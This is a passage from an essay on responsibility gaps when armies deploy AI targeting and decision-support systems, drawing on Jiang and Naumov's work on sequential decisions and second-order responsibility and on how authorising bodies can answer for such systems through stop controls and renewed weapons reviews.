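A fixed order of decisions closes some gaps in responsibility but not all. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses American states where a condemned prisoner is spared only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it, but the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency either, so nobody is responsible for the execution. An army would create the same gap if a system's attack went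 ahead unless both the commander and a legal adviser objected. Letting either of them stop the attack alone would close the gap, because both would then be responsible for a bad attack. But Jiang and Naumov warn that shared responsibility can lead each party to leave the problem to the other, or to blame the other afterwards.

### What an authorising body can commit to

If responsibility moves to the body that authorises a system, that body has to be able to answer for plans it could not foresee. Armies already do something similar when they commission a lieutenant whose orders they can't predict. The army answers for the selection and training, and the lieutenant answers for the orders. With an AI system, there may be nobody to answer for the individual plans. The body can commit to a policy of relying on the system, as a credit committee can, but it has not decided whether a tank should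 go through a particular town.

That policy should at least be specific enough to challenge. The body could state what the system optimises, which operations it suits, how often its surprising plans have worked, and what would lead the army to withdraw it. The body can then defend accepting some failures without knowing which they will be. But a soldier's family may also ask why this plan seemed worth the risk that night. The commander is better placed to answer that question, and can do so only if they considered the plan itself and not just the certificate.

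An authorising body may also be responsible for leaving nobody else able to answer for an outcome. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call responsibility for such a gap "second-order" responsibility. For example, if a conference submission goes unreviewed because the chair never assigned it to anyone, no reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is.

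The same could be true of a body that deploys a targeting system without a control that lets the commander stop it in time. If the system kills civilians, the commander couldn't have prevented it. The body couldn't have guaranteed the civilians' safety either, since a commander with a control might not have used it, and a commander without the system might have attacked by other means. But the body could have ensured that somebody would be responsible for the deaths by fitting a control. It can commit to fitting one without foreseeing any particular target.

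The body also has to renew its commitment when the system changes. Australia reviews new weapons for legality when it acquires them, and The Cove suggests that updating, retraining or replacing a decision-support system's model should trigger another review. Otherwise the body may be vouching for a model that the army no longer uses. Kahn and colleagues add that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior levels of the organisation are at fault, not the individual operator.
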